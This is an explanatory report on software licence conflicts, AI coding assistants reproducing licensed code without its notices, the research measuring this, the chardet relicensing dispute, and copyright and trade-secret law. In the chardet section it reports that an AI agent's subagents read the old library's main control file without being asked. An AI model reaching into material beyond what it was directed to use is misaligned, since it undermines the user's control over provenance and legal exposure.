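Transitive dependencies also caused fewer conflicts than their numbers would suggest. In the 2025 edition, Black Duck attributed nearly 30% of component licence conflicts to them, although they made up 64% of components. The other 36% of components caused about 70% of the conflicts, so each was roughly four times as likely to cause one. Black Duck gives no matching figure for 2026. If the pattern held, most conflicts involved code that a person or an AI assistant had added directly, and a check when it was added could have caught them.

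### The codebase with 2,675 conflicts

The audit's most extreme case of licence conflicts was a large project built with Gradle, a tool that assembles programs, usually in Java, from libraries. Black Duck found 3,235 components in the project, and 2,494 of them (77%) were under the Apache 2.0 licence. It attributes the large number of conflicts to terms in the Apache licence that clash with several other open-source licences.

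Black Duck doesn't name those other licences, but GPL version 2 is the obvious candidate. A single component under that licence could produce most of the conflicts, so a record total doesn't necessarily mean a record number of legal problems. If Black Duck counts pairs of incompatible components, one such component would conflict with all 2,494 Apache components and account for 93% of the 2,675 conflicts. Removing it would resolve all 2,494. If Black Duck counts individual components instead, 83% of the codebase's components were in conflict, and one incompatible licence could again be the reason.

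The conflicts involving Apache 2.0 components were probably with other components rather than with the product's own licence, because Black Duck's table rates permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 as no risk in a closed product. Black Duck's new 59% measure leaves out conflicts between components.

The case had little effect on the averages. Its 2,675 conflicts, spread across 947 codebases, add less than 3 to the mean of 104. Black Duck's explanation of the case doesn't involve copied or AI-written code. An AI assistant may have added some of the libraries, but a large Java product could easily contain thousands of Apache-licensed components without an assistant's help.

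### Licences of AI models inside products

Companies also ship AI models in their products, and each model has its own licence. According to Black Duck's research, 49% of organisations include open-source models in the software they ship. The calendar's maker might add a small language model to interpret phrases such as "the Friday after my next trip".

Licences written for models often prohibit certain uses, as Llama 2's licence and the OpenRAIL family do. If the calendar's maker published the whole product under the MIT licence, it would be telling users they could do anything with it, including things the model's licence prohibits. A model under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence would be a bigger problem, because the company couldn't sell a product containing it.

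Wang and colleagues made the first large study of such conflicts. In February 2025 they searched GitHub for projects that load models from Hugging Face, then used Hugging Face's records to trace each model to its training data and to any earlier model it came from. This gave them 12,180 projects, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. More than a third of these had no declared licence.

The researchers checked each licence against 23 terms, recording what a user can, cannot or must do. They flagged a conflict wherever a product's licence was more permissive than the licence of something it relied on. By this rule, 52% of 68,778 supply chains had at least one conflict. Each chain consisted of a project, a model it used and often a dataset behind the model.

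The 52% almost certainly overstates the legal risk. At least three-quarters of the conflicts between projects and models involved a missing licence or a combination of MIT and Apache 2.0. Missing licences are a real concern, but companies routinely combine MIT and Apache code by keeping both sets of notices, and Black Duck rates both licences as no risk. The rule also flagged GPL version 3 projects that use Apache-licensed models, a combination the Free Software Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation accept.

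Developers' responses suggest which conflicts matter. Wang and colleagues reported 60 cases to developers, choosing popular projects where a change of licence could fix the problem. Developers confirmed 11, rejected 9 and hadn't answered the other 40. All 11 confirmed cases involved a licence written for AI models or a Creative Commons licence, and none was a conflict between MIT and Apache. One of the affected models had more than 107 million downloads, so a single mistake can reach many products.

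AI models probably contributed little to the rise in licence conflicts reported in the OSSRA. Black Duck added a scan for models only in late 2025, as the audit period was ending, and it reports no count of conflicts involving them. The conflict rate among big data and AI companies rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 overall.

Model licence conflicts may be harder to fix than the ones the auditors usually find. A developer can often replace a GPL library with a permissive one that does the same job, but a product may depend closely on the behaviour of one model, and the product's maker can't change the data someone else used to train the model. Wang and colleagues found that half of the licence discussions they sampled on Hugging Face's model pages were still open, compared with 12% of those on GitHub.

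## How assistants reproduce licensed code without its licence

A developer who accepts copied code from an assistant usually doesn't know that it came from another project, although Black Duck's term "licence laundering" suggests intent.

### From a public project to a closed product

A language model learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of existing code. Some model makers try to use only permissively licensed code, but the licence labels they depend on are often wrong. If someone copies a GPL file into a new project and puts the project under the MIT licence, a program collecting training data will probably record the file as MIT-licensed.

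In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such mistakes in The Stack v2, a public training collection of about 583 million files meant to contain only code with a permissive licence or no licence. They used an archive of public version histories to find the project where each file first appeared. About 90 million files were in more than one project, and for 67% of these the collection listed a different project from the original. Nearly 2.9 million files came from projects with restrictive licences. The collection labelled about a third of those as permissive and the rest as having no licence.

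The 2.9 million files are only 0.5% of the collection, and some may be harmless because a file can have a different licence from its project. The collection also deliberately includes unlicensed code, which is a separate legal risk.

Copying between projects also makes memorisation more likely, because the same passage then appears many times in the training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) studied several models with public training data, including two sizes of OLMo-3. The Python functions that the larger OLMo-3 reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce.

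A model tends to reproduce a memorised passage when a request resembles the text that came before that passage in training. If the calendar's developer asks for a function with the same name and description as one in a popular GPL project, the model's most probable continuation may be that project's code. This is more likely if the surrounding code also comes from that project.

Assistants usually reproduce licensed code without its licence because the notice is at the top of the original file and the developer asked for a function from further down. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, a paper on limiting memorisation, reports that models memorised licence texts far more often than any other kind of snippet. But a model that can reproduce the text of the GPL may still output a GPL-licensed function without indicating that the licence applies to it.

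The developer tests the function, finds that it works and accepts it, and a manifest scanner has nothing to report.

### Copies, paraphrases and common idioms

Code can be similar without being copied. Suppose a GPL-licensed library converts vague phrases into numbers of days, and its author decided that "a few" means 4 and "several" means 9. An assistant doing the same job for the calendar could produce any of the following.

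| Output | Example | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same forty lines, including the author's comment "4 feels about right" | Strong, and snippet matching should find it |
| Close paraphrase | New names and a new structure, but "a few" is still 4 and "several" is still 9 | The arbitrary numbers suggest copying, but text matching may miss it |
| Common idiom | `now - timedelta(days=n)` | None, because most Python programmers would write this |

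Meeus and colleagues separated copying from ordinary programming by comparing each model before and after it trained on a particular set of code. For one set of Python functions, the larger OLMo-3 reproduced 1.6% almost word for word after the training, but it had already reproduced 1.2% before. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version and not the earlier one. Most of the near-identical text in this test was therefore either standard code or code the model had already learned. Across all the models and languages, the extra training accounted for near-verbatim copies of 0.3% to 1.0% of functions.

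The researchers also looked for paraphrased code. A coding agent ran each original function and the model's code on the same inputs and compared their behaviour. In 0.3% to 3.4% of cases, the later version's code had different text but behaved like the original in at least 80% of the runs, while the earlier version's code did not. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced its logic in a completely restructured form.

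For the larger OLMo-3, text matching missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. Some of these may not be copies, since the extra training could have made the model a better programmer. The behaviour test also doesn't establish whether a loose paraphrase infringes copyright. But a company that wants to find this kind of reuse can't rely on text matching.

### How often models copied in tests

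*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models copy recognisable code and can name its licence. To exclude coincidence, it counted code as copied only if the original function had more than ten lines and several branches, the model's text was more than 60% similar, and at least one comment was identical.

To check the definition, the researchers gave a model the openings of 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The definition flagged 24 functions from the training data and none of the others. Separately, five developers and three lawyers reviewed 33 flagged pairs. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

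Xu and colleagues then asked 14 models to complete 4,187 Python functions from files that many projects had copied. Each prompt contained the comments and imports from the top of the file, followed by the function's name, inputs and description. When an answer met the definition of copying, they asked the model for the licence. The table shows the results for five of the models and the total for all 14.

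| Model | Functions copied | Permissive licences named correctly | Copyleft licences named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.1%) | 35 of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.0%) | 56 of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.9%) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Codestral | 91 (2.2%) | 67 of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| StarCoder2 | 13 (0.3%) | 3 of 13 | no cases |
| All 14 models | 435 (0.7%) | 249 of 410 | 2 of 25 |

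The definition misses paraphrases and any copy without a matching comment, so the true rates for these functions are probably higher. But the functions came from unusually popular files, which models are more likely to have memorised than ordinary code.

Copyleft functions made up 27% of the test but only 6% of the copies. The models were about six times as likely to copy a permissively licensed function as a copyleft one, perhaps because some model makers filter copyleft code out of their training data. For most of the copies in this test, a company would therefore have had to restore a missing notice, not publish its source code.

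GPT-4o's result on permissive licences is less impressive than it looks, because about 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark were under Apache 2.0. A model that gave that answer every time might have done equally well. Xu and colleagues suggest that model makers try placing the licence notice after the code in training data, since models predict later text from earlier text.

For *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues took Java functions of at least ten lines from 146 popular copyleft projects and asked GPT-4 Turbo to write each one five times. They treated a result as suspicious if JPlag, a plagiarism detector, gave it a similarity above 0.7.

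| What the prompt contained | Average of five attempts above 0.7 | Closest of five attempts above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The function's signature and description | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| The same, plus the rest of the original class | 9.7% | 19.5% |

Colombo and colleagues conclude that accepting one copied passage may make further copying more likely, because the accepted code becomes part of the next prompt. This is plausible, but they didn't test code outside the model's training data, so some of the increase may come from the model imitating the surrounding code.

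Their own examples show how hard it is to tell whether a model has memorised code. Given the rest of a class, the model exactly reproduced a function called getSpeakerBytes. The name follows the pattern of code generated by Google's Protocol Buffers tool, and such classes contain many nearly identical functions, so a model could fill in a missing one without having memorised it. Another example, minimumBribes, solves a popular programming puzzle, and many people have published similar solutions.

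Colombo and colleagues also told GPT-4 Turbo not to copy any known implementation. The instruction had no measurable effect on the functions the model was most prone to copy. A model normally has no record of where a memorised passage came from, so it can't easily follow such an instruction.

Instructions may work better when an agent is choosing among existing works, because it can check a work's terms before using it, which it can't do for a passage it produces from memory. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* introduces a benchmark of commercial tasks and reports far fewer violations when the user explicitly told agents to comply with copyright.

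Earlier work reported much higher copying rates. According to Colombo and colleagues, the 2023 benchmark *CodeIPPrompt* found a chance above 50% of getting copyleft code when the prompt contained a function signature from the training data. Xu and colleagues object that the benchmark treated any reproduction of licensed code as a problem, although open-source licences allow reuse on conditions. Because reported rates differ so much, a copying rate is useful only alongside the prompts and the definition of copying used to measure it.

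The models in the LiCoEval and Colombo tests date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are only a rough guide to current assistants. Model makers may have improved their data and filters since 2024, but larger models may not copy less. Meeus and colleagues found that the larger OLMo-3 reproduced the behaviour of training functions 20% to 70% more often than the smaller one.

### A year of copied passages

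To turn a copying rate into a workload, suppose the calendar's maker has ten developers, who each accept 20 substantial functions from an assistant every week for 46 weeks a year. The company then accepts 10 × 20 × 46 = 9,200 functions a year.

GPT-4o's rate of 1.12% applies only to requests like those in LiCoEval, where the prompt came from a widely copied file. Nobody has measured what share of everyday requests are like these, so the table uses three guesses for that share. Its figures are also based on the assumptions that 6% of copies are copyleft, as in LiCoEval, and that developers accept copied functions as readily as original ones.

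| Share of requests that resemble the test | Copied passages a year | Copyleft passages a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | 6 |
| One in ten | 10 | 0.6 |
| One in a hundred | 1 | 0.06 |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly too high, because many of the calendar's functions will handle its own data and screens. In the second row, the company has ten passages to trace, because copies of permissive code also need their notices restored.

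Finding those ten passages may take longer than dealing with them. A checking tool that wrongly flagged 1% of original functions would produce about 92 false alarms a year. A team whose agents wrote ten times as much code would have ten times as many copies and false alarms.

### Filters and search tools

A suggestion filter compares an assistant's output with an index of public code before the developer accepts it. It can block a match or show the developer where the code appears and under what licence. Like snippet matching, a filter that blocks matches lets short copies through. A filter that cites sources leaves the decision to the developer but may cite the wrong source. For example, the typical function in LiCoEval came from a file found in 54 projects, some of which may have had the wrong licence.

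Filters can also fail to recognise copied code. Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 complaint by the developer Tim Davis, who said GitHub Copilot produced large chunks of his LGPL code even with its public-code filter on. One complaint doesn't show how often this happened, and GitHub may have improved the filter since.

Exact matching is known to work poorly on code with small edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) compares ways of finding a passage's source among 100,000 pieces of code. One is OLMoTrace, which looks for passages that exactly match a model's training text. The paper's own tool, HybridSourceTracker, uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar candidates, then ranks them by comparing fingerprints made with the winnowing method.

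The researchers scored each tool by how high it ranked the true source, where 100 means the source always came first and 50 means it always came second. On passages of about six lines with some names changed, OLMoTrace scored 44 and HybridSourceTracker scored 90. HybridSourceTracker scored about 11 on passages of a line or two. The researchers left out paraphrases, which may not have a single source. HybridSourceTracker needs access to the model's training data, which many model makers don't publish.

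CodeGenLink, an extension for GitHub Copilot, avoids that problem by searching the web. It uses a language model with web search to find related pages, extracts any code from them and discards pages whose code isn't similar enough (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, *CodeGenLink*, 2025). It then looks for a licence in the project's records, the website's terms or the page itself.

In a test on 100 randomly chosen programming tasks, CodeGenLink's search returned 263 links. Human reviewers judged only 14 of them highly relevant, and those covered 11 tasks. The similarity check can remove most of the irrelevant links. At its strictest clone-detection setting, every remaining link was relevant. Across this test and a second set of 101 tasks, CodeGenLink found a licence for 44% of links, and 93% of those licences were correct.

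Code may be copied even if CodeGenLink returns no results for it. Bifolco and colleagues couldn't measure how many sources the tool missed, because nobody knows the true sources of the generated code. A web page with similar code doesn't prove where the generated code came from, since the page's author may have copied its code from elsewhere or had an assistant write it.

### Cleaner training data

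Model makers can try to prevent the problem by training only on permissively licensed code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, reports that the BigCode project reduced more than 102 terabytes of code to 6.4 terabytes under permissive licences for the first version of The Stack. According to the survey, automatic licence detection sometimes lets restricted code through and sometimes removes permissively licensed code. Even if the filtering were perfect, anyone reusing the code would still have to keep the notices that permissive licences require.

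StarCoder2, whose developers checked the licences of its training data file by file, copied no copyleft functions in the LiCoEval benchmark. Xu and colleagues suggest that this check may explain the result, but the evidence is weak because StarCoder2 copied only 13 functions in total. If 6% of copied functions are normally copyleft, a model that copied 13 functions would have about a 45% chance of copying no copyleft ones.

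Removing duplicates from training data should reduce verbatim copying, but it may reduce paraphrasing less. Meeus and colleagues found that functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar logic but different text, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Ordinary duplicate removal compares text, so it would leave most of these counterparts in place. The researchers also tried retraining a model to stop it reproducing memorised functions, but every method reduced its programming ability.

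### Clean-room rewriting

A company that finds a suspicious passage of code can replace it. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never read the original writes new code from that specification. Editing the passage until a matching tool stops flagging it is a much weaker remedy, because the edited code is still based on the old code.

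A coding agent makes the separation hard to maintain. It can read the original code if that code is public or in its workspace, and its model may already have been trained on it. This became a public dispute in March 2026, when version 7.0.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, moved from the LGPL to the MIT licence. The maintainer said he had used a coding agent to rewrite the library from scratch. The original author objected that people exposed to the LGPL code were still bound by its licence. The maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version.

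In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much a low similarity score can prove. They gave three coding agents full copies of six copyleft Python projects and asked for ground-up rewrites, running each pairing of agent and project three times. All 54 rewrites started from the original code, yet 42 scored below 25% similarity and six scored below 5%. The first stage of a rewrite typically took half an hour.

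The scores also varied widely between identical runs. Three rewrites of one project by the same agent scored 48%, 2% and 39%. Someone who wanted a low score could therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring rewrite. In every combination of project and agent, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less.

Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking for evidence of how the code was written, such as the prompts, the logs and the contents of the agent's workspace. A company can keep the original out of the workspace and save those records, but it can't show that the model never trained on the original unless the model maker publishes its training data.

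*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a 2026 paper, describes AI rewriting as a "copyleft-laundering machine". It argues that copyleft worked partly because rewriting a large program cost more than following its licence. Unlike in the practice Black Duck describes, the person doing the rewriting knows which project the code comes from. A successful rewrite would probably not add to the OSSRA's conflict count, because its text would no longer match the original.

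### Did laundering raise the number of licence conflicts?

Black Duck claims that the laundering of snippets from copyleft sources "partly" drives the rise in conflicts. There is no published count of conflicts caused by AI output, or even by copied snippets, so readers can only judge whether the claim is plausible.

Even rare laundering could raise the share of codebases with a conflict. The 12-point rise corresponds to about 114 of the 947 codebases. A single GPL passage could add a closed product to those counted as having a conflict, provided the auditors found the passage and the product had no other conflict. In the middle row of the calendar calculation, a ten-developer company would accept a copyleft passage roughly every 20 months, so some companies' codebases could have been counted only because of laundering.

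Licence laundering is a less likely explanation for the increase of 35 in the average number of conflicts per codebase. A few copied passages would account for little of that increase, unless Black Duck counted each passage's conflicts with other components separately. Growth in the number of components could explain the increase without any laundering.

Black Duck's detection figures show no sign of a surge in copied code either. If auditors had found many more copied passages, the share of components not listed in manifests should have risen, but it may have fallen.

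People also copied code without its licence long before assistants existed. The functions in LiCoEval came from an archive released in October 2021, before GitHub Copilot's general release, and most were already in dozens of projects. Jahanshahi and colleagues studied copying between open-source projects and found a potential licence problem in 39.4% of the project combinations they examined.

Laundering probably contributed to some of the new conflicts, but the available evidence suggests its role was small. Black Duck could test its claim by publishing how many conflicts involved a snippet match in each of the two years. The change between those years would put an upper limit on how many of the new conflicts came from recognisable AI copies, since the matches would also include code that people had pasted.

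## Who owns AI-written code and who answers for copied code

A company can lose control of software it builds with a coding assistant in three ways, and a single function can cause all three. The product may contain someone else's protected code, whose owner can sue. The company's own AI-written code may have no copyright, which leaves competitors free to copy it. Developers may also send confidential code to the assistant's vendor in their prompts.

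### What a copyright owner has to prove

Suppose the author of a GPL-licensed date library sues the calendar's maker in the United States. The author must own the copyright and show that the calendar copies protected expression from the library closely enough for a court to find the two substantially similar. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that copyright covers the way a programmer carries out an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may therefore write a parser that turns "a few days ago" into a date.

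Direct evidence of copying is rare, so claimants usually show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are alike. When an AI assistant wrote the code, the access may have come through the model's training data. If the original is a popular public library, the model probably trained on it. An identical comment or spelling mistake would help rule out coincidence.

US courts often compare programs using a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case. The court breaks the program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. It then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard idioms and anything the task dictates, and compares the rest. The court would filter out the line `now - timedelta(days=n)`. The programmer's decision that "a few" means 4 might remain, though one arbitrary number is probably too little to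 protect. The claim would be much stronger if someone had copied forty lines of such choices in the same order and with the same comments.

The calendar's maker couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the copying. According to FSFE, infringement requires no intent in most jurisdictions, and the party that distributes the copy generally answers for it. Here, that party is the calendar's maker, not the assistant's vendor. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) lists injunctions, damages and product recalls among the possible consequences.

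### Doe v. GitHub

In the main American case about coding assistants, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, complaining that Copilot and OpenAI's Codex could reproduce their open-source code without attribution. Their complaint included examples of nearly verbatim copies. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims remained, none of them for ordinary copyright infringement. Two were for breach of contract, and the third was under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name, a notice or licence terms.

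On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the three judges that the tools do not remove information from an existing copy but create new works that never contained it. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but declined to consider a second theory, about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it.

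In the states the Ninth Circuit covers, leaving out the original author's notice is therefore not enough to violate section 1202(b). The situation is different for a developer who downloads a GPL file and deletes the notice, because the copy contained that notice. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, adds that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability. This concession is somewhat more credible because CCIA had filed a brief supporting the defendants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also argued for the ruling, and Mullin (2026) welcomed it on the group's behalf in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

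The appeal covered only the DMCA claim, so the two contract claims were still open. Neither the appeal ruling nor the contract claims will settle whether a company infringes copyright when it ships a function that its AI assistant copied.

### The Munich rulings on memorised text

A German court went further in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of well-known German lyrics in response to simple requests. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the Regional Court of Munich I largely agreed with GEMA on 11 November 2025 and granted an injunction, damages and a right to information. The court rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

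The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the model itself contained copies of the lyrics it had memorised, because users could retrieve them. On this view, the infringement begins before anyone receives an answer. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court recognised that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made the developer responsible for preventing further infringement.

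The ruling isn't final. The case summary lists it as pending at Munich's higher regional court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling concerns only nine lyrics and that a related Hungarian case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, which sells AI-generated music. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

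If German courts apply this reasoning to software, the author of a GPL function that a model has memorised could sue the model's maker even if no customer has shipped it. But code is harder to protect than lyrics, because there may be only a few sensible ways to write a function. Open-source licences also allow copying on certain conditions, so a court would have to decide whether storing the code in a model meets them.

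The law firm Härting warns that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages against companies that merely use AI tools.

### The chardet dispute

The dispute over chardet, the Python library that moved from the LGPL to the MIT licence after an AI-assisted rewrite, shows how these rules might apply to code. Mark Pilgrim translated the original from Mozilla's C++ code and released it in 2006. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted to get it into Python's standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In February 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude write a replacement in five days. He released it as version 7.0.0 on 2 March, according to *The Chardet Controversy* by the licensing lawyer Meeker.

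Two days later, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to change its licence, and that using a code generator gave him no extra rights. The Free Software Foundation similarly said that the model had "ingested the code it is being asked to reimplement".

**Access** is the easy part of Pilgrim's case. Blanchard first said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, soon pointed out that Claude had consulted one old file. Blanchard later published the session records, which show several more:

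- He told Claude to use information from three old files that he had written himself, apart from a few small fixes by others.
- Claude checked the old library's function signatures so that it could compare the versions' performance.
- Two days after Claude had written the detection engine, its subagents (helper processes that an agent starts) read all 567 lines of the old library's main control file. Blanchard hadn't asked them to. They were looking up how some old options behaved.

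Claude's training had also covered the old library. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet from memory, it explained most of the architecture correctly but left out several parts and invented names for others.

Pilgrim's case is weak on similarity. The plagiarism detector JPlag found three short matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The matches, all of which Blanchard published, consist of import statements, routine command-line code and a chance resemblance between two lists of values.

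Some of Blanchard's figures are weaker evidence than they look. The average similarity of 0.04% is low partly because the old version has about 293,000 lines and the new one 4,000. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code of 5.2.0 unchanged, yet their average similarity was only 3.3% because Blanchard had added so much other code. The maximum similarity for that pair was 80%, which better reflects how much they shared. For 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 the maximum was 1.3%, so the conclusion holds. Blanchard also reports that, according to Git, the program that records changes, none of the new lines are Pilgrim's. That can rule out lines copied intact but not paraphrases.

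A second tool, based on winnowing, found a 10% match between the new detector and the control file that Claude's subagents had read. Most of the match is shared function names, but both files also count null bytes in the same way and contain a similar table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says any programmer would count null bytes that way and that the table records facts. Both explanations are plausible, and a US court would filter out such material before comparing the programs.

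A better objection, from Corbet (2026) in *The relicensing of chardet*, is that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, a matching tool would find little in common, but most people would still call the result a derived work. Low scores in the rewriting experiment by Moumoula and colleagues also proved little about whether the rewritten code was independent of the original. A court would have to compare the programs' structure as well as their text.

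Blanchard replies that the structure changed too. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping a running score. The new one passes the text through twelve steps in sequence, each of which either returns an answer or narrows the list of candidates. He also found the same general techniques in detectors by Google, IBM and a Mozilla developer who wrote his from scratch. This suggests that much of what the old and new versions share follows from the problem they solve.

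On the published evidence, Blanchard has the stronger case under US law. Pilgrim can show access, but access alone isn't infringement, and a strict clean-room process is a way to gather evidence, not a legal requirement. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison that nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in 7.0.0. But Blanchard did most of the analysis himself, and he acknowledges that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

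The uncertainty also affects companies that use chardet. Taylor Wessing points out that the usual installation command began to fetch the relicensed version automatically, so some companies may have adopted it without noticing. One option is to keep the old version for now. Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote that he could stay on 6.0.0 for quite a while.

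Other projects have since raised the same question:

- In October 2026 Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, described ArtCraft, a set of open-source programs that a developer built with Claude Opus 5.5 to replace seven Adobe products. The developer says he used only public specifications and observation. Adobe keeps its source code private, so access would be harder to prove than in chardet's case.
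- In November Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's computers, moved its code from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding AI-assisted licence laundering, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

### Copyright in the company's own AI-written code

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The inventor Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question itself. Because Thaler named no human author, the case also doesn't settle how much human work is enough for copyright.

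According to FSFE, the US Copyright Office took the view in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't make the user an author, because they convey ideas and the system determines how those ideas are expressed. The same prompt can produce different results each time, which shows how little the user controls. Repeated prompting doesn't make the user an author either, since copyright protects original expression, not effort.

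FSFE compares this with a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a charity gave a sculptor detailed instructions. The sculptor was an author of the statue, and the instructions counted only as ideas. A photographer, by contrast, can own a photograph because the camera mechanically records a scene the photographer arranged.

Applied to the calendar, these principles give roughly the following results.

| How the company produced the code | Likely position in the United States |
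|---|---|
| A developer wrote the date parser and an assistant fixed a bug | The developer's recognisable work keeps its copyright |
| A developer asked for a parser and accepted the answer | No copyright in the parser |
| A developer substantially rewrote the assistant's answer | Copyright in the human changes, if they are creative enough |
| A developer designed the program's structure and filled it with generated functions | Copyright may cover the structure but not the individual functions |

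The last row follows the Copyright Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. Its author kept the copyright in her text and in the way she arranged the text and pictures, but not in the pictures. A company whose agents also design the architecture would have a weaker claim than she did.

British law could give a different answer. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. If a developer set up the task and accepted the parser, the developer or the employer might own it, but the vendor that built the model could argue that it made the arrangements. FSFE notes that no court has yet applied the section to language models' output.

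Courts that require human authorship may still disagree about whether prompting counts as authorship. A Munich court denied copyright protection to three logos but left open the possibility that a person's successive prompts could make the output reflect their personality. The Copyright Office, by contrast, compares successive prompts to repeated rolls of the dice.

Open-source licences depend on copyright, which entirely generated code may lack, so a developer who releases such code under the GPL may be unable to enforce its terms. Blanchard moved chardet from MIT to 0BSD, a licence with practically no conditions, partly to avoid this problem. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, suggests a similarly permissive licence for wholly generated projects. It would leave existing notices in place in files that mix human and generated code, since the notices apply only to the protected parts.

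None of this removes other people's rights. If an assistant edits a GPL library, the modified library still contains the original author's work. The Software Freedom Conservancy, in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, tells developers to keep such changes under the project's own licence. It also advises against assuming either that assistants remove copyright or that they don't, because many of the legal questions remain open.

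### Trade secrets and contracts

Code with no copyright can still be a trade secret, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The code must be valuable because others don't have it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it confidential. If the calendar runs only on the company's servers, trade secret law may protect the date parser quite well against an employee who takes a copy to a competitor.

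Trade-secret law does not stop a competitor from building the same feature independently, and it usually does not stop one from working out the method by studying a lawfully obtained product. It is therefore less useful for code that customers download, especially JavaScript, which browsers receive in readable form. A contract can forbid customers from copying or reverse-engineering the product, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Copyright would also apply to strangers who find the code after a leak.

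A company that wants both kinds of protection needs records of what its developers wrote, changed and designed, which FSFE also recommends keeping.

### What leaves in a prompt

A developer asking for help with the calendar may paste in source code, customer data or a server log containing a password. An agent may send more than the developer realises, because it chooses which files to read. Taylor Wessing warns that uncontrolled prompting can weaken a trade-secret claim by disclosing the information and undermining the company's argument that it took proper care.

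Sending code to a vendor doesn't automatically end its secrecy. Companies already store confidential code with hosting services under contracts that limit what the host can do with it. The important terms are how long the vendor keeps prompts and whether it trains models on them. Retained prompts can leak in a breach or come out in a lawsuit. A model trained on them could also memorise a passage and reproduce it for someone else.

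Data terms often differ between personal and business accounts for the same tool. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. The change covered Claude Code on personal accounts but not on commercial ones. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in, and that it would keep the data for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Vendors revise these terms, so a company should rely on its current contract and settings.

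A developer who uses a personal account at work may therefore agree to training on company code that the company's contract forbids. Taylor Wessing recommends banning private accounts for company code and getting written commitments on training, retention, deletion and subcontractors.

### Do vendors disclaim liability?

In the 2026 OSSRA report, Black Duck writes that vendors of AI coding tools "typically disclaim liability" for intellectual-property problems in generated code. This omits an important exception, the indemnities that several of the largest vendors have promised business customers. Under an indemnity, the vendor agrees to defend the customer against certain claims and pay the resulting costs.

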